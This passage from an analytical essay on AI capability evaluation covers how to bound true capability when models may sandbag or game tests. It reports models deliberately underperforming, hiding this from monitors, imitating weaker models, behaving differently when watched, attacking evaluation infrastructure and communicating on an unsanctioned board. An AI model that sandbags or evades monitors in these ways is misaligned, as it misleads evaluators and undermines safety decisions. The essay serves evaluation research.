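The evaluator can widen the bounds to allow for missed cheating, but this requires an estimate of the detection rate, which can change with what the model knows. *What Lies Beyond Perception* describes a 2025 experiment in which Li, Phuong and Siegel told models to sandbag and had an AI monitor read their reasoning and answers. The monitor missed 2% to 6% of successful sandbagging attempts when the models didn't know about the monitor, and 16% to 36% when they knew about it and were told to hide what they were doing. A miss rate measured under the first condition would be several times too low for the second. Detection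 rates may also go out of date quickly, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

### One model that is both honest and gaming

The bounds for manipulated cutoffs divide cases into manipulators and non-manipulators. A single AI model can't be classified this way, because it may attempt one task honestly and game the next. Its behaviour may depend on whether it recognises that it is being tested.

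Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, cites earlier studies suggesting that models can tell tests from real use. In an experiment also described in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Tice and colleagues (2025) told Mistral Large to do its best, but the model also found a developer's note that gave it an incentive to underperform, and its score dropped. When they deleted a phrase saying that someone was monitoring its answers, it returned to full performance. This was only one model, and the experiment did not establish why it held back. Still, if a few words about monitoring can affect performance this much, two evaluators could get different scores from the same model on the same tasks.

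Mixed behaviour is less of a problem within a single test, because the pass/fail bounds treat each attempt as a separate case, even if the same model produced both the honest and the gamed ones. The bounds can be wrong when an evaluator uses a rate of deliberate failure measured on a different test. If a model deliberately fails 2% of harmless office tasks, that is weak evidence of how many it would fail on a biological weapons test, where it may have more reason to hide what it can do.

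Gaming can also be a matter of degree. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies an economic theory about employees who neglect whatever their bosses don't measure. It assumes that good work has several qualities, that the evaluation measures only some of them, and that the agent has limited effort to divide among them. Let $w$ be the real value of a quality, $r$ the reward for it in the evaluation, and $v$ how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent. The agent then gives a measured quality the weight $vr + (1-v)w$ and an unmeasured one only $(1-v)w$.

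Suppose a coding agent can put effort into passing the automatic checks, which the evaluation measures, and into security, which it doesn't. Both are equally valuable, with $w = r = 1$, and $v$ is 0.5, so the agent gives the checks a weight of 1 and security a weight of 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent will spend 80% of its effort on the checks and 20% on security, instead of the ideal 50% each. Every attempt is skewed toward the checks, but none is a cheat that a reviewer could flag.

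The result depends on the agent behaving as if it maximised a weighted sum of this kind. If it does, the bounds hold when the automatic check covers everything that counts as solving the task, because each attempt is still either a pass or a failure. But if the task was to write secure code and the check doesn't test for security, any of the 270 unflagged passes might be false. The evaluator should then fix the check or state that the bounds apply only to code that passes it.

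### Attempts that affect one another

The confidence intervals around the bounds assume that attempts are independent, which may not hold even when developers try to keep attempts separate. For example, METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

If attempts come in groups of $b$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the pass rate is larger than for independent attempts by a factor of

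$$1 + (b-1)\rho.$$

With 500 attempts in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 500 attempts are then equivalent to about 135 independent ones, and the upper end of the confidence interval rises from 0.68 to 0.71. If all 500 agents share one message board and the correlation is still 0.3, their attempts are equivalent to only three or four independent ones.

Copies of one model can also act alike without communicating. In the example, the verdict would change if five of the unflagged failures were concealed passes. Five people would be unlikely to each decide independently to fail on purpose, but five copies of a model could all do so because of one shared habit, such as failing whenever a task involves malware. The evaluator should therefore consider how likely that one habit is, rather than treat the five failures as independent decisions.

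Worst-case bounds for the attempts that took place are based on how many results could be wrong, so they hold whether or not the attempts influenced one another. An evaluator who knows when a communication channel opened can flag all the later attempts. If it opened after 350 of 500 attempts, the 150 flagged attempts make the interval at least 30 percentage points wide, but it is still valid. The confidence intervals need a different calculation that treats each group of connected attempts as a single unit.

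### Why behaviour alone gives no upper bound

The most serious objection is to the upper bound, which safety evaluators need most. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Ahmed Mahran proves that a model can hide an ability perfectly if it can imitate a weaker model exactly. His argument is about which inputs a model or a judge can tell apart.

For example, a judge might send a model 20 worked solutions to arithmetic problems, one at a time. Each solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a single-digit final answer. The model has to send back a solution that the judge can't distinguish from the original, but the judge looks only at final answers.

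A strong model that understands both the reasoning and the answer could always return a valid solution with the same final answer as the one it was given. A weak model that can read only the answer could do the same. Both pass all 20 tests with identical replies, so the judge can't tell that the strong model also recognises flawed reasoning. The judge can still detect an even weaker model that misreads 8 as 3, because that model gives the same reply to a valid solution ending in 8 as to one ending in 3, and the reply must be wrong for at least one of them.

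Suppose we add a second judge who checks the reasoning. The strong model can now prove its ability by returning flawed solutions when it receives flawed ones. If it hides this ability instead, it keeps returning valid solutions and fails on the ten flawed ones, as the weak model does. Better judging lets the strong model show more of its ability but doesn't force it to.

A model can copy a weaker model's behaviour in full if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the weaker model can. No behavioural test can then distinguish the two, no matter how many rounds it has or how the evaluator chooses the questions. If the weaker model's true capability is 0.60 and the stronger model's is 0.90, both values fit the same log, so both belong to the identified set.

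A detector that treats poor performance as a sign of concealment would flag the model that misreads 8 as 3 and miss the strong model that conceals its ability. The auditors in the sandbagging audit made a similar mistake when they suspected a weak model that was not sandbagging.

These results show that perfect imitation is possible in principle, not that real models do it. A model would have to be able to predict how the weaker model behaves, including its typical mistakes, and compute the right replies. It would also have to be disposed to give those replies. The proof further assumes that a model's reply depends only on the current input and any random seed, not on earlier questions, and that any two inputs are either fully distinguishable or not distinguishable at all. Most real imitations are probably imperfect, but an imperfect imitation reveals only that the model differs from the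 one it was copying. To conclude that the model is hiding capability, the evaluator needs to know how an honest model would have replied.

### Behaviour that tests rarely trigger

A model doesn't have to imitate a weaker one on every input if tests rarely include the inputs that matter. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car rarely tested in snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. He studies models that act exactly like a safe model except on certain trigger inputs, which are rare in tests but common in use.

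If a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs are triggers, the chance that $m$ random inputs include none is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With one trigger per 1,000 inputs, an evaluator who runs 500 tests has a 61% chance of seeing none. They need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

Srivastava turns this into a limit on how well anyone can estimate the harm a model will do. Let $\delta$ be the share of triggers in real use and $L$ the difference between average harm on triggers and on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimation, there will be a model, safe or unsafe, on which its average error is at least

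$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

For example, suppose half of the inputs in real use are triggers, and the unsafe model does harm on every trigger and on no other input. If only one test input in 1,000 is a trigger, then after 500 tests the error is at least 7.6 percentage points for one of the two models. A model that misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test would fit this description, because most test inputs show such signs and most real ones don't.

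Srivastava shows that choosing each question in light of earlier answers doesn't help an evaluator find triggers faster in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered unpredictably. But the guaranteed error is then much smaller, at most $\varepsilon/4$, because such triggers are also rare in real use. He needs cryptography to get triggers that are common in use but impossible to find by testing. Someone in the real setting has a secret key for making them, and the evaluator can't compute the function that the model uses to recognise them. Few concerns about sandbagging involve someone with such a key. His limits also apply only if the evaluator has no samples of real use and can't look inside the model.

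Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, separate claims about a model's average performance from claims about its worst case. A random sample of tasks can still be used to estimate the average, whatever the model is like inside, as long as the model doesn't change during the evaluation. But they prove that testing a limited number of inputs can't, in general, show that a model makes no mistakes on any task, because all its mistakes could be on a small group of tasks that nobody tried.

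The bounds on true capability concern an average, so they avoid the problem of rare mistakes. But an evaluator who wants a separate average for each of several settings needs more attempts. A margin of error of 5 points takes up to 384 attempts per setting, so ten settings take up to 3,840. Wu and colleagues show that, without some known connection between the settings, no method can do substantially better than testing each one separately.

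But random sampling estimates how often the model succeeds on the test, not how often it could have succeeded. Mahran's objection therefore stands, but the upper bounds never came from behaviour alone. The 0.64 figure depended on the assumption that every unflagged failure was real, and the proof confirms that no amount of further testing could have replaced that assumption.

### When cheating is evidence of skill

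In a cybersecurity test, counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because the attempt may itself be a cyberattack. When models in AISI's tests attacked systems other than the target, they sometimes attacked the one they were running on. In the impossible test that set off a security alert, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

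A model that breaks into the grading server has shown that it can break into a server, though not that it can break into the target. The attempt doesn't count towards true capability, but real attackers don't follow the evaluator's rules, and a safety threshold is usually about whether a model can help with attacks.

Counting every flagged pass as a success would be the wrong way to solve this. Suppose that, of the 40 flagged passes in the example, the model looked up the answer online in 25 and broke into another system in 15. The 25 lookups are evidence only that the model can use a search engine. If a security expert judges that each of the 15 break-ins was at least as hard as the assigned task, the evaluator can also report the share of tasks on which the model could carry out an attack of at least the assigned difficulty, by any route. The lower bound on this share is 285 out of 500,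 or 0.57, compared with 0.54 for true capability.

The upper bound already counts every flagged attempt as a pass, so it stays at 0.64 if the evaluator still trusts the unflagged failures. But a break-in much harder than any assigned task might be the most important result of the test, and a pass rate can't show that, so the evaluator should describe it separately. Guessing a default password, by contrast, deserves little credit, so someone has to judge how difficult each shortcut was.

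### In defence of wide intervals

The best defence of the bounds is that each of these objections applies to an assumption the evaluator added, which may be false, and not to the bounds themselves. Dropping that assumption widens the interval, which then correctly reflects what the evaluator knows.

| What the evaluator assumes about the 500 attempts | Bounds on true capability |
|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged all the gaming | 0.54 to 0.64 |
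| Unflagged passes are honest, but any failure may be deliberate | 0.54 to 1 |
| Reviewers caught at least half of the false passes, and any failure may be deliberate | 0.46 to 1 |
| Nothing | 0 to 1 |

The lower rows of the table give an upper bound of 1 for every model, so they can't help a safety evaluator tell a harmless model from a dangerous one. Reporting only the recorded score of 0.62 would not separate those models either. With the table, though, a developer who wants to clear the model has to defend the assumption in the top row, and critics know which one to challenge.

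The interval of 0.54 to 1 is still useful because it shows that the model can do more than half of the tasks, provided the unflagged passes are genuine. That may be all a buyer or an evaluator with a lower threshold needs to know.

### What access to model internals could add

To bring the upper bound below 1, an evaluator needs evidence that the model can't choose. One possible source is a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activations. Suppose a probe fires on a share $s$ of deliberate failures and a share $e$ of honest ones. If it fires on a share $h$ of all unflagged failures, then by a correction that Srivastava uses for rare triggers, the estimated share of deliberate failures is

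$$\frac{h-e}{s-e}.$$

Suppose the probe has $s = 0.80$ and $e = 0.05$, and it fires on 18 of the 180 unflagged failures, so $h = 0.10$. The estimated share of deliberate failures is then 0.067, or 12 of the 180. Adding these 12 raises the upper bound from 0.64 to 0.664, above the threshold of 0.65. But if the probe fires on 10% of honest failures rather than 5%, false alarms explain all 18 cases and the estimate is zero. Even with the original error rates, chance alone leaves a range of about 2 to 22 deliberate failures, and the verdict changes at five.

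A weaker probe needs far more data because the number of samples required grows with $1/(s-e)^2$. Estimating $s$ is also hard because, as with fine-tuning, the evaluator usually has to do it on models that researchers have trained to sandbag.

Mahran points out a general limit of probes. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model distinguishes them internally, but if the readings are the same, the model may still distinguish them in a way the probe doesn't pick up. Probes are therefore better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent, unless they lose none of the information in the activations they read.

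Evaluators can also add random noise to a model's weights, as Tice and colleagues did. Honest models got worse as the noise increased, while models that were underperforming on purpose sometimes improved, probably because the noise disrupted the concealment before it destroyed the ability. When a system instruction told the model to underperform, the score rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The evidence is thinner for models without such an instruction. If honest passes increase under noise, the evaluator gets a better lower bound. If they don't, the model may be honest, or the noise may have damaged the ability before it disrupted the concealment. Mahran expects that to happen more on tasks that need many layers of processing.

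Records that the model can't alter are also useful. Mahran proves that a model that controls one source of information and hasn't affected the others can use that source to hide only what all the others miss, provided the evaluator checks the sources against each other. For example, a model may report that it failed to get into a server, but the server's log will show whether it got in. The model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for such a log because the model writes both the reasoning and the answer. Running the same AI monitor three times similarly adds little, because it can't distinguish anything on the third reading that it couldn't on the first.

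### What evidence of cooperation could add

If a model is trying its best, its failures are evidence of what it can't do. The evaluator doesn't need perfect cooperation for this. Suppose the model makes an honest effort on at least a share $k$ of the tasks that it could pass, and let $E$ be its pass rate with all flagged attempts counted as passes. Leaving sampling error aside,

$$C \le \frac{E}{k}.$$

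With $E = 0.64$, a $k$ of 0.95 gives an upper bound of 0.67, and the model stays below the threshold of 0.65 only if $k$ is more than about 0.985. The closer the score is to the threshold, the more cooperation the evaluator has to prove. If $E$ were 0.40, a $k$ of 0.62 would be enough.

What a model says about its own abilities is not good evidence for $k$. An evaluator can test a model's claim that it can do something, but a model can falsely claim to be unable just as it can fail on purpose. Comparing monitored work with apparently unmonitored work might help, because a cooperative model should do equally well on both. Wang and Huang suggest estimating how much an evaluation influences an agent's behaviour by comparing that behaviour with and without the evaluation. Equal results would be encouraging, but a model that recognised both situations as tests could also produce them.

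Evidence about what the model can recognise might be more convincing. To hide only its dangerous abilities, a model has to tell dangerous tasks from harmless ones. If it can't, it has to underperform on both or on neither, and a good score on the harmless tasks would be evidence of effort on the dangerous ones. But a model could fake being unable to tell the tasks apart, so the evaluator would have to establish this inability from the model's internals rather than its answers.

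## Deciding at a threshold and redesigning the test

An evaluator with an interval for true capability can compare it with the threshold and reach one of three conclusions. If the lower bound is at or above the threshold, the model has reached it. If the upper bound is below the threshold, the model has not. If the threshold lies between the bounds, the evidence is not enough to decide.

In the 500-attempt example, the model is below the 0.65 threshold if reviewers flagged all the gaming. If they may have missed up to 25 gamed attempts, the verdict is undetermined. To allow for sampling error as well, the evaluator should apply the rule to the ends of the confidence interval, which leaves the verdict undetermined in both cases.

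### Choosing an action without a verdict

The developer still has to decide whether to add safeguards. One simple policy is to treat a model as if it had crossed the threshold whenever tests can't determine whether it has. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability, without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

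This policy doesn't account for the downside of needless safeguards. It treats a model with bounds of 0.10 to 0.66 the same as one with bounds of 0.64 to 0.90. Minimax regret accounts for both applying needless safeguards and omitting necessary ones. Regret is how much worse an outcome is than the best one the evaluator could have achieved by knowing the model's true capability. The evaluator calculates the largest possible regret for each action, then chooses the action for which that maximum is smallest.

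Let $L$ and $U$ be the bounds and $T$ the threshold. Suppose regret grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold. Treating the model as above the threshold costs $a$ for every point by which it really falls short (a needless point), so the worst regret is $a(T-L)$. Treating it as below costs $b$ for every point by which it really exceeds the threshold (a missed point), so the worst regret is $b(U-T)$. The evaluator should therefore treat the model as above if

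$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{T-L}{U-T}.$$

With bounds of 0.49 and 0.69, the model could be as much as 16 points below the threshold or 4 points above it. Treating it as above the threshold is right only if each point missed above the threshold does more than four times as much harm as each point of needless caution below it.

| What the evaluator assumes about the 500 attempts | Bounds | Verdict at 0.65 | Treat as above if a missed point costs more than |
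|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged all the gaming | 0.54 to 0.64 | Below | No cost is high enough |
| Up to 25 more gamed unnoticed | 0.49 to 0.69 | Undetermined | 4 needless points |
| Up to 50 more gamed unnoticed | 0.44 to 0.74 | Undetermined | 2.3 needless points |
| Unflagged passes are honest, but any failure may be deliberate | 0.54 to 1 | Undetermined | 0.3 needless points |

A developer probably pays about the same for needless safeguards whether the model is one point below the threshold or 16. If each point above the threshold does $1 million of expected harm without safeguards, the worst regret from leaving them out is $4 million with an upper bound of 0.69, so they are worth adding if they cost less than that. The decision then doesn't depend on the lower bound.

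Minimax regret uses only the ends of the interval. An evaluator who thinks that 0.60 is far more likely than 0.69 can't express that without assigning probabilities that the data don't supply. The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. The developer pays for the safeguards, while most of the harm from a missed capability would fall on other people. Someone other than the developer should therefore help set the cost ratio before anyone sees the score.

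### Tossing a coin, and ignoring small doubts

If the evaluator can randomise the decision, doing so is the best choice under minimax regret. Suppose both kinds of point carry equal weight, and the evaluator treats the model as above with probability $d$. The worst expected regret is then the larger of $16d$ and $4(1-d)$, which is smallest when the two are equal, at $d = 0.2$. At that probability it is 3.2 points, compared with 4 points for always treating the model as below. The four-to-one rule therefore applies only if the evaluator has ruled out randomising.

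Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, concede that this feature of minimax regret may be controversial. They use the method to decide whether Colombia should raise the ability score students need for a subsidy. The answer is to leave the cutoff alone in five of the nine cases they calculate, and to raise it with a probability between 6% and 24% in the other four. A government could apply such a probability by raising the cutoff for that fraction of students. That makes less sense for a dangerous model, because releasing the weights to a fifth of users may do as much harm as releasing them to everyone.

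Qiu and Stoye also solve the problem with sampling error included. The decision maker sees an estimate with standard error $\sigma$, and gaming or some other fault may have shifted the quantity it measures by up to $k$ in either direction. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same and

$$k \le \sigma\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25\,\sigma,$$

the smallest worst-case regret comes from acting on the estimate as though $k$ were zero. The recorded score of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.022, so an evaluator who was sure that the model had gamed at most 13 of the 500 attempts could simply compare 0.62 with 0.65. With so few attempts, sampling noise already makes the decision random enough that a further coin toss would not help.

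With 10,000 attempts, the rule would let evaluators ignore gaming only if it affected no more than about 0.6% of attempts, so small amounts of gaming matter more when the test is more precise. Even when the rule lets evaluators ignore gaming, they should publish the full interval, because a reader who fears missed capabilities more than needless safeguards may reach a different decision from the same data.

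### METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR rejected its three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, but still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

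The verdict therefore assumes that Sol did not depart sharply from the trend and that OpenAI's scores did not understate its ability. Concealed ability or weak elicitation would threaten the verdict, but cheating on those other benchmarks would not, since it would only have made Sol look stronger.

Trends are a poor basis for deciding close cases at a safety threshold, but METR did not treat this case as close. If a model is far enough below a threshold, a forecast can be badly wrong without changing the verdict. But METR did not say how large a departure from the trend would have changed its verdict, so readers can't work out the margin for error.

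METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and reported cases of cheating and concealment, which suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour too. METR warned that fewer visible problems in a later model could mean that it had learned to evade monitoring. Evaluators should likewise be slow to reduce the allowance for unnoticed gaming just because reviewers flagged fewer attempts.

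METR has relied on different assumptions in other assessments. For GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped persuade METR that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review could detect deliberate underperformance only if the model's written reasoning revealed it. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background trends. METR ran only a few supplementary tests of its own, so its assessment depended heavily on the accuracy of Anthropic's information.

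### Anthropic's November 2026 decision

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

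The observed evidence alone would not have settled whether the threshold had been crossed. The threshold requires that the pace of progress has doubled and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values on both sides of 2. METR roughly guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would satisfy the second condition.

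Minimax regret would have supported Anthropic's decision without any forecast. The interval extends 0.5 below the threshold of 2 and 0.8 above it, so with equal costs the company should act as if it had crossed. Using the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, which METR got by varying its analysis, the two distances are equal, and any extra weight on a missed acceleration tips the decision the same way. (Neither range is a true worst-case bound, so this is only a rough check.)

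Anthropic's policy sensibly allows it to act on expected acceleration. Benchmark scores appear after the research that produced them, so a developer who waits for a clear trend may act too late. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in its first prospectus, in October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened.

The drawback of relying on expectations is that outsiders can't check them. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts of how future models would score but could not publish them, because Anthropic redacted them. Readers can't judge the forecast from the company's incentives either, because they conflict. Meeting the threshold brings extra obligations and scrutiny, but a company selling shares may also benefit from telling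 investors that its research is speeding up, and it has legal reasons to disclose risks.

Wording can matter a lot near a threshold, as a dispute about Anthropic's August risk report shows. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

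METR was right about the wording. An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but nobody could measure the pace of research precisely enough to exclude 2.1. Under the three-way rule, Anthropic should have reported the result as undetermined. METR considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's November assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it.

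Anthropic's evidence had been weaker in February, when it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold then in force. That judgment assumed that staff could assess the model's abilities accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. The November judgment relied on a different assumption, that the company could forecast its own progress.

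### Private tests with randomly chosen tasks

Better tests can narrow the interval without stronger assumptions. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies how an evaluator should choose tasks when a developer trains its model to score well on them. In the paper's setup, the evaluator first announces how it will choose and score the tasks, and the developer then picks the model it expects to score highest. The evaluator wants the model to do well on all the tasks that matter in real use, but knows only some of them.

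They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks can't guarantee the best model for society. The developer will pick a model that does best on the published tasks, but another model could always be better overall because it does much better on an important unlisted task. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so a particular fixed test may still do no harm if it happens to cover what matters.

The evaluator can do better by keeping the tasks private and drawing one at random. A developer who can't tell which task will come up has to prepare for everything that might. How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Let $\mu$ be the true importance of each task, $\tilde\pi$ the probability the developer gives to its being drawn, and $B$ the largest difference between any two possible models' scores on the same task. The loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

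$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. Suppose programming, security and translation deserve weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the developer expects 60%, 30% and 10%. Then $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0.1. If no two models differ by more than 20 points on any task, the loss is at most 8 points. (The bound is generous: a direct calculation gives $2B$ instead of $4B$, and so a maximum loss of 4 points.)

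One task gives a very noisy score, and using more tasks reveals more about how the evaluator chooses them. If the evaluator draws $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds from a universe of $N$ tasks, and the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, the bound on the loss grows to

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+N}.$$

With 400 tasks and a weekly leaderboard, this reaches 57% of its maximum after a year at ten tasks a week, but only 12% at one task a week. However, if scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, the weekly score has a standard error of about 0.09 with ten tasks and 0.3 with one, which would make the one-task leaderboard almost useless for comparing models.

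Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can counteract the leak by continually adding tasks in neglected areas. If each round corrects a tenth of the selection, the part of the bound from the original bias shrinks to about 12% of its starting value after 20 rounds. In simulations based on a multiple-choice benchmark, the developer's advantage from learning the selection kept growing without these corrections, but peaked and then declined with them. But writing and adding tasks takes a lot of work. Stanford's HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

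Private tests also reduce public trust. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a company that runs a secret test may also sell services to the developers it ranks. They recommend keeping the questions and answers private but publishing what the test measures, how it is scored and the evidence supporting it. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works roughly this way. AI tests need stricter secrecy because an evaluator who reaches a model through the developer's servers has to send every question there, where the developer can store it.

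Truong and colleagues would keep scoring cutoffs secret too. This would help with safety thresholds, because a developer who doesn't know the cutoff can't aim just below it. But a developer could reasonably object if a regulator halted its work under a secret rule. Secrecy also doesn't prevent weak elicitation, since a developer who wants a low score can test a model half-heartedly without knowing the questions.

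### Tests with a built-in ceiling

A test can also be designed so that a score above a known ceiling suggests the model has learned its answers. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) changes each question so that it has several correct answers, then counts only one of them, chosen at random, as right. For example, a model might have to solve an arithmetic problem and then give either the result plus 1 or the result minus 1. Even a perfect model will match the chosen answer only about half the time. With four possible answers, the ceiling is 25%.

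A model that scores significantly above the ceiling has probably seen the chosen answers or learned them from repeated scoring. With 500 questions and a ceiling of 50%, 269 right answers are enough to be significant at the usual 5% level. Ishida and colleagues simulated a developer who sees only overall scores and repeatedly combines three models, keeping the combinations that score best. The original models scored about 40% each, but the final combination reached 56.52%, above the 50% ceiling.

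The size of the excess also gives a lower bound on gaming. Suppose a model has learned a share $g$ of the chosen answers and would solve a share $C$ of the other questions honestly. With two possible answers, its score is

$$S = g + (1-g)\frac{C}{2}.$$

Since $C$ is at most 1, $g$ must be at least $2S - 1$. For the combined model, this minimum is about 13% of the answers, ignoring sampling error.

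A score below the ceiling is much less informative. A model that can solve 60% of the questions should score 30%. If it has also learned 20% of the answers, it scores 44%, which is still below the ceiling and so isn't flagged. An evaluator who assumed the model had not seen any answers would double that score and estimate its true capability at 88%, but a score of 44% is consistent with any true capability from 0 to 88%. Ishida and colleagues propose an extra check for partial leaks, but it requires a trusted evaluator with access to the original answers. A developer who knows about the ceiling could also deliberately keep the model's score just below it.

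Choosing answers at random also makes scores noisier. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy rises from about 0.011 to 0.027, so the evaluator needs six times as many questions for the same precision. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it rises from 0.003 to 0.012, which requires 16 times as many. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a leaderboard. The design does little for a safety threshold, because a model that hides its ability will already score below the ceiling.

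### Reviewing transcripts and repeating suspect attempts

Reviewing transcripts more carefully can narrow the interval. In the 500-attempt example, the 50 flagged attempts account for the entire 10-point gap between 0.54 and 0.64. If closer reading shows that 20 of the 40 flagged passes were legitimate, the lower bound rises to 0.58. Closer reading can also turn up new suspect attempts and widen the bounds, but it then justifies a smaller allowance for unnoticed gaming.

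CAISI recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms later but can't recover cases the reviewers never flagged. Its AI reviewers became more reliable when it gave them the intended solution to each task and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. But people have to write the examples separately for each benchmark and check what the reviewers flag, and a file of solutions that makes review easier could end up in the next model's training data.

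Publishing transcripts lets others do some of this work. When the SWE-bench community discovered that models could find fixes in a project's version history, its members could check published logs to see how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard. Evaluators who want to protect a private test can publish transcripts for only some of the tasks.

Repeating the flagged attempts with the loophole closed helps even more, because it replaces missing results with real ones. Suppose the model legitimately passes 20 of the 50 flagged tasks on the second try. Its pass rate is then 290 out of 500, or 0.58. Allowing for 25 unnoticed cases in either direction gives a range of 0.53 to 0.63, which is half as wide as before and entirely below the threshold.

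The repeated test has to measure the same capability as the original. CAISI found that models mostly used the internet to install software, but on cybersecurity tasks they also consulted manuals and a public database of factorised numbers. Cutting off all access would stop models from looking up solutions, but it would also remove help that a real attacker would have, so the repeated test could understate the danger. Closing loopholes also won't make a sandbagging model reveal what it can do, so the allowance for concealed passes has to stay.

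### A template for reporting a bounded result

An evaluator can report a bounded result in a single table. The entries below use the 500-attempt example, with invented details where the example had none. The evaluator should fill in the first three rows before running the test.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Share of the stated tasks that the released model would solve in one attempt, at full effort, offline, for at most $50 of computing, with no further training |
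| Threshold | 0.65 |
| Cost of mistakes | A missed point costs five times as much as a needless one, in the judgement of a named outside panel |
| Attempts | 500 attempts, 310 recorded passes; one version tested, after three planned rounds of elicitation |
| Flagged attempts | 40 passes and 10 failures; three AI reviewers read every transcript and people checked every flag |
| Bounds if reviewers flagged all gaming | 0.54 to 0.64 |
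| Further assumption, and the reason for it | At most 25 more attempts gamed unnoticed, based on a random sample of unflagged transcripts |
| Bounds with that assumption | 0.49 to 0.69 (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.73) |
| Breakdown point | Five concealed passes, if the model could have passed every flagged task |
| Verdict | Undetermined |
| Action | Treat the model as above the threshold, because five is more than the required cost ratio of four |
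| Next step | Repeat the 50 flagged tasks with the loopholes closed, and keep every individual result so that others can recompute the bounds |
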